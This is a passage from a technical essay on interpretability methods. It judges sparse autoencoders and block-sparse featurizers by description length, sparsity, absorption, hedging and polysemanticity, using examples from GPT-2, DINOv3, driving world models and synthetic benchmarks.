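The split dictionary has an L0 of 0.19 instead of 0.20, but its description is longer, so the rule rejects it. If the concepts coincide on 8% of inputs, the split dictionary takes $2H(0.02) + H(0.08) = 0.685$ bits, and the rule accepts it.

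It might seem that one dictionary captures more structure than the other, but both contain exactly the same information. Anyone who knows which of the three split features is active knows whether A and B are present, and the reverse. The best joint code therefore has the same length for both dictionaries. The whole difference comes from coding the features separately, which wastes an amount known as the total correlation:

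$$\sum_i H(z_i) = H(z_1, \dots, z_m) + \mathrm{TC}(z_1,\dots,z_m)$$

The first term on the right is the joint entropy, the length of the best code for all the features together. The total correlation, TC, is zero if the features are independent and positive otherwise.

| Concepts | Dictionary | L0 | Separate entropies | Joint entropy | Total correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | A, B | 0.20 | 0.938 | 0.938 | 0 |
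| Independent | Split | 0.19 | 0.954 | 0.938 | 0.016 |
| Together on 8% | A, B | 0.20 | 0.938 | 0.680 | 0.258 |
| Together on 8% | Split | 0.12 | 0.685 | 0.680 | 0.0055 |

Among dictionaries that carry the same information, the one whose features are closest to independent has the shortest description. Preferring it is reasonable, but this preference is based only on statistics and doesn't distinguish useful feature splits from useless ones. The letter P presumably appears in physics texts more often than chance would predict, because it can stand for pressure or power. If it appears there often enough, minimizing description length will favor a separate feature for P in physics.

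The threshold is low. If each concept occurs on 10% of inputs, splitting saves bits once the two occur together on about 2.5% of inputs, which is 2.5 times the rate expected by chance. If each occurs on 1%, the threshold is about 2.7 times chance. Many pairs of related concepts in ordinary text must exceed that. *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs*, which uses L0 as the rate, also finds that efficient codes bundle concepts that often occur together.

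The condition is somewhat stricter in a dictionary of fixed width because, as Ayonrinde and colleagues point out, a combined feature takes a place that could have gone to a new direction. The choice depends on whether the bits saved by the combined feature are worth more than the reduction in error from the new direction.

The split dictionary's single vector for "both" fixes the ratio between the strengths of A and B. If those strengths vary independently, the split dictionary reconstructs some inputs badly and may fail the tolerance. If they rise and fall together, the split dictionary sends one strength where the unsplit dictionary sends two. At 5 bits per strength, this saves 0.05 bits per input in the example where the concepts coincide on 1% of inputs, more than the 0.016 bits that splitting wastes. The rule would then accept the split even though A and B coincide no more often than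 chance.

The rule can select a dictionary that memorizes inputs. In the earlier example with ten independent concepts, the best joint code took 10 bits for both the Full and the Lookup dictionary. With separate coding, Lookup's 1,024 features take 11.4 bits in total, while Full's 20 features take 20 bits. Full takes more because it has a feature for each side of every concept, such as "formal" and "informal", and one is always off when the other is on. The rule therefore selects Lookup, and over a million inputs the extra bits needed to describe its larger decoder are too few to change this. A dictionary with one feature per concept, where "informal" is represented by the "formal" feature being off, would take 10 bits and beat both. The rule would select this better dictionary only if it were among the candidates.

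### Animals and birds

Total correlation also explains why trees shorten descriptions. Suppose a tenth of inputs mention an animal and 2% mention a bird, which is always an animal too. According to Ayonrinde and colleagues, a conventional SAE would learn two features that are never active together, "bird" and "other animal". These take

$$H(0.08) + H(0.02) = 0.5436 \text{ bits}$$

A tree sends "animal" first, and says whether the animal is a bird only when there is one. A fifth of the animals are birds, so this takes

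$$H(0.1) + 0.1 \times H(0.2) = 0.5412 \text{ bits}$$

The tree reaches the joint entropy exactly, because it sends nothing the receiver could have inferred. Its L0 is 0.12 instead of 0.10, since a bird activates two features. (Ayonrinde and colleagues write this L0 as $p_A + p_{B|A}$, which would be 0.30, but the average number of active features is $p_A + p_B$.) Someone choosing by L0 would therefore always reject the tree, even though choosing by bits would always favor it.

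The tree saves less than half a percent over the conventional SAE here, which is little reason to build a more complicated SAE. It saves much more over a dictionary that has overlapping features for "animal" and "bird" but codes them separately, which takes 0.610 bits. That dictionary gives the same explanation as the tree, "animal, bird", and differs only in the code. Trees may therefore be most valuable for stopping the rule from penalizing overlapping features that people find natural. The encoder and decoder have to share the same hierarchy, so someone has to specify it or training has to find it.

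### Two explanations of the same activation

Interpreting an activation with an SAE takes two steps. The SAE turns the activation into a list of features, and then a person or a language model labels each feature. The interpretation is ambiguous if different lists fit the activation equally well, and L0 and squared error often can't distinguish between those lists.

To see this, take two perpendicular directions of length 1, $d_1$ for French text and $d_2$ for law. Let a third dictionary vector be $d_3 = 0.8\,d_2 - 0.6\,d_1$, which points toward law and away from French. An activation of $d_1 + d_2$ then has two exact descriptions:

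$$d_1 + d_2 \;=\; 1.75\,d_1 + 1.25\,d_3$$

Both use two features and have no error. With a perfect label for $d_3$, such as "law, and less French than otherwise", the explanations would agree. But real labels come from examples, and the examples for $d_3$ might suggest "English contracts". The first list would then describe the text as French law, and the second as English contracts with a strong French component.

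An encoder returns only one list for each activation, so a user may never notice the problem. But another encoder trained for the same dictionary could return the other list, and it isn't obvious why either should count as the correct explanation.

Description length can break the tie. Suppose each active feature's strength follows an exponential distribution with mean 1. Each unit of strength then adds 1.44 bits to the message. The strengths sum to 2 in the first list and 3 in the second, so the first is 1.44 bits shorter if $d_2$ and $d_3$ are equally common. But if $d_3$ were three times as common as $d_2$, it would take about 1.6 fewer bits to identify than $d_2$, and the second list would be shorter.

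If the features are independent and have the assumed frequencies, the shortest list is also the most probable one, because a list with probability $p$ takes $-\log_2 p$ bits. Language-model features are not independent, though. The frequencies also come from the encoder's own output, so an encoder that often picks $d_3$ makes $d_3$ look like the better choice. Description length gives a definite answer in most cases, but that answer depends partly on the encoder.

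Even when minimum description length gives a definite answer, the dictionary it selects may not describe what the network does. Ayonrinde and Jaburi acknowledge that ensuring SAE explanations pick out features that affect the network's behavior remains an open problem.

### Does a short code suit a human reader?

The case for the rule assumes that the shortest code is the easiest for people to understand, or at least that shorter codes tend to be easier. Ayonrinde and Jaburi defend a version of this, arguing that good explanations compress observations by exploiting regularities and that simplicity is a sign that an explanation is true. But they describe several kinds of simplicity that can rank explanations differently, and say that the right measure for interpretability is still an open question.

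Bits seem a poor measure of human effort in at least one respect. A feature active on one token in ten takes 3.3 bits to report and one active on one token in a million takes 20, but the rarer feature isn't six times as hard to understand. If "Arabic script" is rare in one dataset and common in another, it takes more bits to report in the first, but it is equally hard to understand in both.

Ignoring the size of the decoder also makes more sense for a machine than for a person, who has to learn what each feature means before using it. If someone only wants to understand a few hundred tokens, learning the dictionary could be most of the work, and a narrower dictionary might be better even though its messages are longer.

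Bolik and colleagues provide some evidence that SAE features follow the model's organization more closely than a human one. They measured how similar two words were by the overlap between their active features. Rankings based on this overlap barely correlated with human judgments of typicality, such as that a robin is a more typical bird than a penguin. The rankings agreed better with similarities computed directly from the model's activations. Although the study didn't test description length, it suggests that a faithful summary of the activations may not be arranged the way a person would arrange it.

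### How wide a dictionary the rule allows

Without the decoder term, the rule limits width only through the bits needed to identify active features. A new feature is worth adding if it saves any bits, which allows very wide dictionaries. Restoring the decoder term changes this less than one might hope.

In GPT-2 small, a new dictionary vector takes $768 \times 8 = 6{,}144$ bits. If it saves 10 bits each time it is active, for instance by replacing two features with one, the savings exceed those 6,144 bits after 615 uses. With 65 active features per token, a billion tokens contain 65 billion uses, enough for about 106 million features to be active 615 times each. The real limit would be lower, since it is generous to assume that every new feature saves 10 bits, but it would still double whenever the dataset does. The width that minimizes description length would then depend on how many activations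 the sender transmits, which has nothing to do with how the network works.

The tolerance has a similar influence. Ayonrinde and colleagues note that the rule can't always exclude lookup tables and other extremes, because the outcome depends on the dataset and on $\varepsilon$. They suggest studying how the best width and sparsity change with the tolerance. Without such a study, a user who has no principled reason for choosing a particular $\varepsilon$ can't justify the resulting width either. Finding the minimum also takes a lot of compute, because it requires training many SAEs. Ayonrinde and colleagues propose adding the entropy to the training objective as a possible way around this.

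No published study appears to have used minimum description length to choose the width of a language-model SAE and then checked whether the chosen features were better. For GPT-2, Ayonrinde and colleagues calculated the description length of only one existing SAE and two extreme alternatives. Fel and colleagues later compared dictionaries by description length, but for a vision model. The closest precedent for a language model is the total-information score that Bricken and colleagues tried and then abandoned.

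Published figures allow a rough calculation of which SAE the rule would select. In the GPT-2 results of Choi and colleagues, a TopK SAE with 3,072 features explained 92% of the variance with 64 active features, and one with 12,288 features explained 92% with 32. At 7 bits per strength, the first takes about 892 bits per token and the second 541. At this tolerance, the rule selects the wider SAE, and the minimum, if there is one, may be at an even greater width. That choice may be reasonable, but it shows that the rule doesn't automatically favor small dictionaries. The rule also doesn't account for the loss of reproducibility that Choi and colleagues found when they widened a TopK dictionary for CLIP.

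## Comparing dictionaries of different structure

In all the dictionaries so far, each feature is a single direction. This suits a concept that varies only in how strongly it is present, but works less well for the orientation of a curve, which runs through 360 degrees and returns to where it started. In the image classifier InceptionV1, an SAE covers these orientations with many features, each active over a narrow range of angles. Fel and colleagues found a single group of directions that stayed active at every angle, with the position inside the group giving the angle.

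They call dictionaries of such groups block-sparse featurizers (BSFs). Each feature is a block of $b$ dictionary vectors, which together span a small subspace. Leaving out constant offsets, the reconstruction is

$$\hat{x} = \sum_{g \in S}\,\sum_{j=1}^{b} z_{gj}\,d_{gj}$$

where $S$ is the set of $k$ active blocks out of $G$. The encoder computes $b$ coordinates for every block, which may be negative, and usually keeps the $k$ blocks whose coordinates have the largest overall length. That length shows how strongly the concept is present, and the coordinates show which version of it is present. With $b=1$, a BSF is a TopK SAE whose strengths can have either sign.

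### Why L0 can't rank them

L0 for a BSF could count active blocks or active coordinates, and neither count gives a fair comparison with an SAE. Counting blocks favors large blocks, since a single 768-dimensional block could reconstruct every 768-number activation perfectly with an L0 of 1. Counting coordinates favors the SAE, because it can use any 64 of its directions, while a BSF has to take them in fixed groups. The SAE can therefore in principle match any reconstruction the BSF produces from the same vectors.

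*Interpreting Driving World Models with Spatial Block-Sparse Features* (Tao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares SAEs with 4,096 features to BSFs with 1,024 blocks of four, allowing 64 active features or blocks in each. On the larger of the two training sets, the basic BSF explained 75% of the variance and the basic SAE 68%. But the BSF used 256 coordinates and the SAE 64. With the unordered count and 5 bits per coordinate, the BSF's message takes about 1,621 bits and the SAE's about 791. The BSF has the lower error and the SAE the lower rate, so neither is better on both measures.

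### The four-part formula

Fel and colleagues solve this by also sending a correction for the remaining error, $r = x - \hat{x}$. Ramirez and Sapiro did the same for images, but they coded the error exactly, while Fel and colleagues code it only down to the tolerance $\delta$. The description length is

$$L_\delta(x) = \log_2\binom{G}{k} + L_\delta(z) + L_\delta(r) + \frac{1}{N}L(D)$$

The description length per token is the sum of the bits that specify which blocks are active, their coordinates, and the correction, plus a share of the bits for the dictionary, which the sender transmits once for $N$ tokens. Every dictionary should have the same error after the correction, so a worse reconstruction takes more correction bits. Each dictionary then gets a single number instead of a point on a rate-distortion curve.

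**Which blocks are active.** Naming 16 of 8,192 blocks takes about 164 bits. If each block has four vectors, the dictionary has 32,768 vectors and uses 64 at a time. An SAE that chooses any 64 of 32,768 directions needs about 664 bits to name them. To make up the extra 500 bits in the correction, the SAE would have to reduce the error in each of 768 dimensions by a factor of about 2.5, assuming all these errors stay above $\delta$.

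**The coordinates.** For each block, Fel and colleagues measure how often it is active, $p_g$, and the variances $\sigma_{gj}^2$ of its coordinates when it is. They then use the Gaussian rate:

$$L_\delta(z) = \sum_g p_g \sum_{j=1}^{b} \max\!\Big(0,\ \tfrac12\log_2\frac{\sigma_{gj}^2}{\delta}\Big)$$

**The correction.** This uses the same formula, with the variances of the remaining error along its principal directions.

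**The dictionary.** Specifying a $b$-dimensional subspace of a $d$-dimensional space takes $b(d-b)$ numbers. (A plane through the origin in three dimensions takes two.) At $\tfrac12\log_2 N$ bits per number, the share per token is

$$\frac{1}{N}L(D) = \frac{G\,b\,(d-b)}{2N}\log_2 N$$

To see how the terms combine, suppose an activation has 768 uncorrelated dimensions, each with a variance of 1 and a permitted error of 0.2. The shares of variance explained below are invented, the error is spread evenly, and the dictionary term is left out.

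| Dictionary | Variance explained | Naming | Coordinates | Correction | Total bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0 | 0 | 892 | 892 |
| 16 of 8,192 directions | 50% | 164 | 55 | 508 | 727 |
| 16 of 8,192 blocks of four | 65% | 164 | 169 | 310 | 643 |
| 64 of 32,768 directions | 80% | 664 | 179 | 0 | 843 |

The dictionary in the bottom row has the lowest error and needs no correction, but its description is 200 bits longer than the blocks' description. The top row is the baseline, the plain Gaussian code from the earlier comparison with GPT-2, and its correction has to encode everything.

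### Block sizes for DINOv3

Fel and colleagues applied the formula to 288 dictionaries trained on the final layer of DINOv3. They trained three types of BSF, with 4,096 to 32,768 blocks, 8 to 64 of them active, and block dimensions from 1 to 32.

The Grassmannian BSF, which keeps the vectors within a block perpendicular and uses the same weights for encoding and decoding, gave the clearest result. At a tolerance of 20%, blocks of two to four dimensions gave the shortest descriptions, and the best size fell somewhat as the number of blocks grew. The vanilla BSF, which learns its encoder and decoder separately, did best with one to three dimensions, so single directions were sometimes best. This matters because the vanilla BSF with $b=1$ is the closest of these models to an ordinary SAE. The third type, which uses a penalty to limit the number of active blocks, tolerated the largest blocks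 but needed more correction bits. The minima were shallow and the grid was coarse, so Fel and colleagues trust the general trend more than any particular block size.

The comparisons hold $G$ and $k$ fixed while $b$ changes, so naming the active blocks takes the same number of bits at every block size, and the 500-bit saving in the earlier example does not arise. A dictionary with $b=1$ has a quarter as many vectors as one with $b=4$, and a quarter as many active coordinates, as in the middle two rows of the table. The curves show whether larger blocks save more bits in the correction than their extra coordinates take. A direct test of the naming argument would compare 16 of 8,192 blocks of four with 64 of 32,768 single directions. Both settings are within the range of the sweep.

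Fel and colleagues also measured how many dimensions each block used, mainly with the stable rank, which is the total variance of a block's coordinates divided by the variance in its strongest direction. For example, a block with variances of 4, 4, 2 and 2 has a stable rank of 3. The average stable rank was near 3 even for blocks with 16 dimensions, and they conclude that DINOv3's features are roughly three-dimensional on average.

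That number depends on both the measure and the model. The effective rank, which gives more weight to the weaker directions, implies that 16-dimensional blocks used about 10 dimensions in both the vanilla and the Grassmannian BSF. *Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* (2026) reports an average stable rank of about 5.3 for blocks of the same size in a model that controls robots.

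### How the noise model and token count matter

Fel and colleagues use a smoother rate, $\tfrac12\log_2(1+\sigma^2/\delta)$, which differs most from the Gaussian rate when the variance is close to the tolerance. The variance of the remaining error can be that close at a 20% tolerance. With the smoother rate, the totals in the table become 993, 913, 894 and 1,228 bits, and the 64 directions in the bottom row go from slightly better than no dictionary to much worse.

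This happens because the smoother formula includes bits for more accuracy than the tolerance requires. For a Gaussian error with variance $\lambda$, its rate is enough to reduce the final error to $\lambda\delta/(\lambda+\delta)$. In the bottom row this is 0.1, half the permitted error, while without a dictionary it is 0.17. The formula therefore no longer compares the dictionaries at the same distortion. The problem nearly disappears at a tolerance of 1%, where Fel and colleagues still found an advantage for blocks, so smoothing can't fully explain their result.

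Rounding the coordinates also adds error. The formula allows an error of $\delta$ for each coordinate in addition to $\delta$ for each dimension of the correction. With 768 dimensions, the total error can therefore exceed the intended amount by up to 8% for a code with 64 active coordinates, and by up to 2% for one with 16. This slightly favors larger blocks.

The Gaussian assumption can also put blocks at a disadvantage by overstating the bits they need. Suppose a two-dimensional block holds points spread evenly around a circle, and the permitted error is 1% of their variance. Coding the two coordinates as Gaussians takes 6.6 bits, but rounding and sending the angle takes only about 4.2. The formula uses only variances, so it doesn't count the bits saved by this kind of curved structure.

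The number of tokens can also reverse the ranking. With 8,192 blocks, the dictionary term over a million tokens is 250 bits per token for blocks of four and 63 for single directions. Adding these to the figures in the table gives 893 bits for the blocks and 790 for the 16 directions, so the directions need fewer bits. Over a hundred million tokens, the terms shrink to about 3 bits and 1 bit, and the blocks need fewer again.

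### Coding features separately

The 500-bit difference in naming arises because the SAE's code treats every set of 64 directions as equally likely. If the directions were always active in the same groups of four, the sender could transmit a list of the groups once and then name 16 groups in 164 bits, as for blocks. The list would take about 426,000 bits, or less than half a bit per token over a million tokens.

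So the extra bits come from coding the directions separately, which Ayonrinde and colleagues require so that people can understand each feature alone. A block relaxes this requirement, much as their trees do, by treating several related directions as one unit. This is fair only if a person can understand the block as a whole. In that case, its shorter code reflects structure that the reader of an SAE has to find.

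A similar objection applies to coding neighboring parts of an image separately. Vision models divide an image into patches and compute an activation for each. Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues (2026), in *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts*, point out that the usual SAE objective treats the features of different patches as independent, so shuffling the patches doesn't change it. But in the vision model DINOv2, a patch's neighbors predict its activation better than randomly chosen patches from the same image do.

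Spatial-SAE divides its features into two groups. It encourages the first group's activations to be similar in neighboring patches and uses the second group for local details. On synthetic data, it recovered the known concepts better than a standard SAE in 288 of 300 settings. Single features also detected labeled classes better on DINOv2 with TopK, where their score relative to a linear readout rose from 57.5 to 65.4. The reconstructions were usually worse, mainly in fine spatial detail.

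The four-part formula also codes every patch separately, for SAEs and BSFs alike. Suppose half of the active features carry over from one patch to the next, and the code uses this. Naming 16 blocks then takes about 102 bits instead of 164, and naming 64 directions takes about 423 instead of 664. The gap between them falls from 500 bits to 321. In practice, blocks may carry over more often than directions. Fel and colleagues found that with 64 active features, maps of where each feature was active were about five times smoother for blocks of four than for single directions.

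### Driving world models

Tao and colleagues used the four-part approach in November 2026 to choose a block size for driving world models, which predict how a road scene will develop and plan the car's actions. They trained BSFs with blocks of 4, 8, 16 and 32 dimensions on one middle layer from each of three models. Each BSF had 1,024 blocks, 64 of them active. Unlike Fel and colleagues, they set a single error budget for both the coordinates and the correction.

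Blocks of four gave the shortest description in every model at tolerances of 20%, 10%, 5% and 1%. They also ranked first in all 216 sensitivity comparisons, which varied the bits for storing the dictionary, the number of tokens that share those bits, and the method of allocating error. This is good evidence that the ranking doesn't depend on these accounting choices. But all the comparisons used the same 12 dictionaries, each trained once, so they don't show whether the ranking would hold if the dictionaries were retrained.

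The best block size was also the smallest one tested. Without results for one, two or three dimensions, the study doesn't show where the minimum is or whether blocks need fewer bits than single directions. Keeping 64 blocks active also put large blocks at a disadvantage. At 32 dimensions each, 64 blocks use 2,048 coordinates, as many as the activation has in one of the three models. A fairer test would reduce the number of active blocks as their size increases.

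### Do other tests favor blocks?

Fel and colleagues built synthetic activations from 128 known factors, half of them straight lines and half curved shapes such as circles and spheres. Each activation was the sum of four factors. The best-matching block explained 93–97% of a factor's variance on average, depending on the type of BSF, while the best-matching SAE directions explained about 53%. This test favors blocks because the data are sums of the kind of low-dimensional shapes that blocks can represent.

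Jerpelea and Ananthram (2026), in *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers*, ran a similar test and gave the SAE a better chance by grouping its directions after training:

| Method | Factors independent | Factors correlated |
|---|---|---|
| SAE, single directions | 36% | 36% |
| SAE, best grouping after training | 65% | 59% |
| BSF | 77% | 77% |

Grouping closes much of the gap, so the SAE had learned much of the structure but spread it over several features. The blocks were also flawed, since some factors were split between two blocks and some blocks contained up to three unrelated straight-line factors.

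The four-part formula doesn't always penalize such merging. Suppose three straight-line factors are never active together. Merging them into one three-dimensional block leaves a third as many features to choose from, which saves 1.6 bits whenever one is active. But the sender must then transmit three coordinates instead of one. With the Gaussian rate, merging saves bits overall if each factor's variance, when active, is less than about 16 times the tolerance. The formula can therefore favor a block that mixes concepts when the tolerance is loose.

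Jerpelea and Ananthram tried to remedy this by letting blocks differ in size, but none of their methods worked. One used a selection score that subtracted a penalty for each extra dimension, in the spirit of minimum description length. They calculated that the right assignment of factors to blocks would have had a lower training loss than equal-sized blocks, but training didn't find it.

On real images, Fel and colleagues tested how well the single best feature could detect each ImageNet class. Blocks beat single directions at every sparsity level. But the test gives larger blocks an advantage, because it fits a direction inside each block to the class labels, whereas an SAE feature has only one direction. The gap kept widening as blocks grew, so class detection doesn't support the optimum of two to four dimensions found using description length.

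Blocks had less of an advantage when Tao and colleagues compared them with a better SAE. They tested how well single features located cars, large vehicles, roads and traffic lights. After training on the larger dataset, the basic SAE had an average F1 score of 0.24 and the vanilla BSF 0.33. A Matryoshka SAE, which trains nested dictionaries of increasing width, scored 0.34 even though it explained less of the variance than the BSF (67% against 75%). A dictionary without blocks can therefore also learn features that match these objects.

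Steering experiments have the same counting problem as L0. *Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* describes changing features inside a robot-control model to make it reach for a different object. The table gives the effect of these changes in new scenes as a fraction of the effect of replacing the original activations.

| Where the change was made | Dictionary | Features changed | Coordinates changed | Effect reproduced |
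|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word naming the object | BSF | 2.2 | 6.5 | 84% |
| Word naming the object | SAE | 3.5 | 3.5 | 82% |
| Image patches | BSF | 20.4 | 61 | 85% |
| Image patches | SAE | 36.3 | 36.3 | 97% |

The BSF needs fewer features in both cases, but the SAE needs fewer coordinates and, on image patches, reproduces more of the effect.

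## Testing whether the shortest code finds the true features

In synthetic data, unlike in real networks, the true concepts are known. Researchers choose a set of directions, decide how often each one is present, and add up the ones present to make each activation. A good score should favor the dictionary that contains those directions. Below, "concept" means a direction used to generate the data, and "feature" still means an entry of the learned dictionary.

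### A turn at the right dictionary size

The earliest result was encouraging and came from "Features as the Simplest Factorization", an informal research note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023*. The note proposes defining a network's features as the parts of the simplest sparse description of its activations, which would also determine how many features to look for.

To measure simplicity, the researchers write the activations as a product of two matrices, one holding the feature strengths and the other the dictionary. For each matrix, they sort the entries into a histogram with 100 bins, treat the histogram as a probability distribution, and add up $-\log_2 p$ over all the entries, where $p$ is the probability of the entry's bin. The sum for both matrices is the "total information". A larger dictionary adds information to the dictionary matrix, but it may allow a sparser code,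 which reduces the information in the feature strengths.

They tested this on sparse vectors projected at random into 32 dimensions. They learned dictionaries of many sizes, with different sparsity penalties, and plotted squared error against total information. The curve turned, or "bounced", where the dictionary had exactly as many vectors as there were concepts. Dictionaries of that size made up the frontier and also matched the true directions best. They measured the match by averaging the cosine similarity between each concept and its closest dictionary vector, as Sharkey, Braun and Millidge also do in *Minor sparse coding update*.

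Anthropic's researchers wrote that finding such bounces in real data would be significant evidence for "real features". But they stopped using total information later that year, after trying it on a language model.

The synthetic test was probably easy. The note doesn't mention any tendency for particular concepts to occur together, and if concepts are independent, coding the true features separately wastes no bits. Results were much worse in later tests where the concepts depended on one another.

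### Absorption and hedging

Absorption can happen when one concept implies another. Suppose "animal" and "bird" are perpendicular unit-length directions $a$ and $b$, so a text about a bird has the activation $a + b$. A faithful SAE activates both features with a strength of 1. Another SAE has a "bird" feature that points along $a + b$, and leaves "animal" off for bird texts. Both reconstruct the activation exactly, but the second SAE lowers L0 from 2 to 1 and the L1 penalty from 2 to 1.41. Its user sees an "animal" feature that activates on dogs and fish but, for no apparent reason, not on birds.

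Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries Theory for Interpreting SAE Representations*, shows that this is a general property of the L1 objective. In an optimal dictionary, no feature turns on only while another is active, which is what a separate "bird" feature would do. Absorption and feature splitting are therefore poor evidence about whether the network represents hierarchies. Dorrell also finds that, as the dictionary widens, the optimum keeps dividing the data until every distinct direction in the data has its own feature. Nothing in the training objective stops this division at the right dictionary size, so if description length reaches a minimum there, the minimum has to come from how one counts the bits.

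Minimizing the number of bits doesn't rule out absorption either. In the earlier example with animals and birds, the absorbed pair took fewer bits than the overlapping pair, unless the code accounted for the hierarchy.

Hedging is a different problem, caused by minimizing reconstruction error. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) finds that an SAE with fewer features than there are concepts merges parts of correlated concepts, and that narrower SAEs do this more. A dictionary with a single vector and no offset shows why. Suppose 30% of inputs mention an animal, and a third of those mention a bird. A vector pointing exactly at "animal" leaves a squared error of 0.10, because it misses every bird. The best vector leans 22.5 degrees toward "bird" and reduces the error to 0.059, but it also adds some "bird" when reconstructing animals that aren't birds.

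Chanin and colleagues argue that real SAEs almost certainly meet both conditions for hedging, too few features and correlated concepts. They suspect hedging is one of the main reasons SAEs do worse than classifiers trained on labels.

### What happens when L0 is too low

An SAE with enough features can still mix concepts if its L0, the average number of features active on an input, is too low. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) built data from five perpendicular concepts, each present on 40% of inputs, so that two were present on average. The first concept had a correlation of 0.4 with each of the other four. An SAE with an L0 of 2 learned all five correctly. When they started an SAE at the correct solution and trained it with an L0 of 1.8, it moved away from that solution, and the features for the other four concepts each picked up a component of the first. When the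 correlation was negative, the component was negative too. In a language model, the feature for French poetry might then contain a small negative component of the Harry Potter concept.

The larger experiment had 50 concepts, 11 of them present on average. The SAE learned the concepts exactly with an L0 of 11 and still got many of them right with 18, but with 5, every feature was a mixture of concepts. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso then built an SAE by hand from the true directions and limited it to an L0 of 5 as well. Its squared error was 4.88, compared with 2.73 for the trained SAE with the wrong features. The usual frontier would rank the correct dictionary below the incorrect one, as it did at every L0 below 11.

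They also prove that, for an SAE without offsets, the correct dictionary isn't even a local minimum of the error if some inputs contain more concepts than the SAE may report. Tilting one correct feature slightly toward another concept lowers the error, so the wrong features aren't an accident of training. Recovering from a bad start is also hard. SAEs that began with an L0 of 20 and came down to 11 found the right features, while those that began at 2 and went up to 11 kept many wrong ones.

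Minimum description length helps find the true features only if the tolerance for reconstruction error is strict. With 50 features and 7 bits per strength, a message takes about 56 bits at an L0 of 5 and 112 bits at an L0 of 11. If the tolerance allows an error of 3, the rule selects the shorter message and therefore a mixed dictionary. It selects the true dictionary only when the tolerance is too tight for any SAE with a lower L0. A tolerance that tight is possible in a toy model, where the right dictionary leaves almost no error, but SAEs for language models leave a good deal of variance unexplained. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso object that the rule can't choose L0 at a given width, because it compares only SAEs with nearly equal reconstruction. At a fixed width, choosing the tolerance is nearly the same as choosing L0.

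Their own alternative uses the geometry of the dictionary instead of bits. If many features contain a piece of the same concept, their vectors will resemble each other. The average absolute cosine similarity between pairs of dictionary vectors should therefore be lowest at the right L0, and in the toy model it was. For SAEs with 32,768 features on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, the similarity rose sharply below an L0 of about 200, and features also recognized labeled concepts best near that L0. Many public SAEs have an L0 below 100. On one Gemma layer, however, the similarity barely changed over a wide range above 200, so the measure is better at ruling out a low L0 than at finding the best one.

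Doubling L0 from 100 to 200 at that width lengthens the message from about 1,675 bits to 3,150. If these researchers are right, the extra bits are worth sending because they let each feature stand for one concept, a benefit that neither the rate nor the error measures.

### Sixteen thousand known concepts

Results from a toy model with 50 concepts may not hold for a language model, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, built a much larger test with 16,384 concepts in 768 dimensions. The most common concepts appear in up to 40% of inputs and the rarest in 0.05%, and an average input contains 34 concepts. About two-thirds of the concepts belong to trees, in which a child can be present only with its parent and never with its siblings. The test also includes weak random correlations between concepts. Since there are far more concepts than dimensions, the concepts' directions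 overlap, and a typical concept has a cosine similarity of about 0.15 with its closest neighbor.

They trained five kinds of SAE with 4,096 features, at L0 values from 15 to 45, with five runs for each setting. To score a feature, they found the concept closest to it in direction and checked whether the feature was active exactly when that concept was present. The F1 score penalizes both false alarms and misses, and is 1 for a perfect detector.

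Matryoshka SAEs had the best F1 score, about 0.88 at their peak, but reconstructed the activations poorly. Matching-pursuit SAEs explained the most variance but had poor F1 scores. At the same width and L0, the unordered count gives both the same message length, about 391 bits at an L0 of 25. Choosing between them by error at equal bits would therefore favor matching pursuit, despite its worse features.

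To see where the low error came from, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso reduced the number of dimensions from 1,536 to 256, which makes concepts overlap more. As the overlap grew, the other SAEs explained less variance, but matching pursuit explained more, even though its features matched the concepts less well. It seems to have used chance overlaps between directions to fit the activations, without learning what had generated them. Stronger correlations had a similar but milder effect on most designs, raising variance explained and slightly lowering F1.

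Linear classifiers trained on the same activations reached an average F1 of 0.974, so the activations contained the information needed to detect the concepts. But the classifiers had labels and a threshold tuned for each concept, so a method with neither may not be able to match their score.

This test is arguably unfair to description length because it excludes the right answer. A dictionary of 4,096 features can't contain 16,384 concepts, whereas some dictionaries in Anthropic's test had the correct size. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso made the SAEs too narrow on purpose, arguing that SAEs for language models always have fewer features than the model has concepts. That is a plausible assumption, but nobody knows how many concepts a language model has. They also acknowledge that they can't know how much correlation, hierarchy or overlap would match a real model.

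Overlap can make the shortest code wrong even when the dictionary is wide enough and the error is zero. In *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) give an example in which two concepts point in opposite directions. If their strengths are 1.0 and 0.8, they nearly cancel, leaving only 0.2 of the stronger one in the activation. An SAE with exactly the right directions encodes this as one concept at a strength of 0.2. That code reconstructs the activation perfectly and is shorter than the true code, which has two strong concepts. No method could recover the true code from that activation alone. Cui and colleagues prove that SAEs do recover the concepts when these are extremely rare, because then two of them hardly ever occur together.

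### A third axis for polysemanticity

*The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs*, which Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello released in May 2026, turns observations like these into a theory. It takes L0 as the rate $R$ and squared error as the distortion $D$, and adds a measure of how mixed the features are. If $d_i$ are the $m$ dictionary vectors and $v_\ell$ the true concept directions, polysemanticity is

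$$P = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\Big(1 - \max_{\ell}\,\cos^2(d_i, v_\ell)\Big)$$

A feature that points along one concept adds nothing to the sum. An equal mixture of two perpendicular concepts adds 0.5, and an equal mixture of four adds 0.75. The sum does not depend on how many concepts the dictionary covers, so a dictionary with a thousand copies of one correct direction gets a perfect score of zero.

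The rate-distortion-polysemanticity function is the lowest rate that any SAE in a given family can reach within limits on both of the other quantities:

$$R^*(D_0, P_0) = \min\{\,R \;:\; D \le D_0,\; P \le P_0\,\}$$

The idea has a parallel in image compression. Blau and Michaeli showed in 2019 that a code with low rate and low distortion can still produce images that look wrong to people, and they added perceptual quality as a third axis. They could measure it by comparing the statistics of decoded and real images. Polysemanticity is harder to measure because measuring it requires knowing the true concepts. The same paper uses the theory to check benchmark scores that might serve as proxies for polysemanticity.

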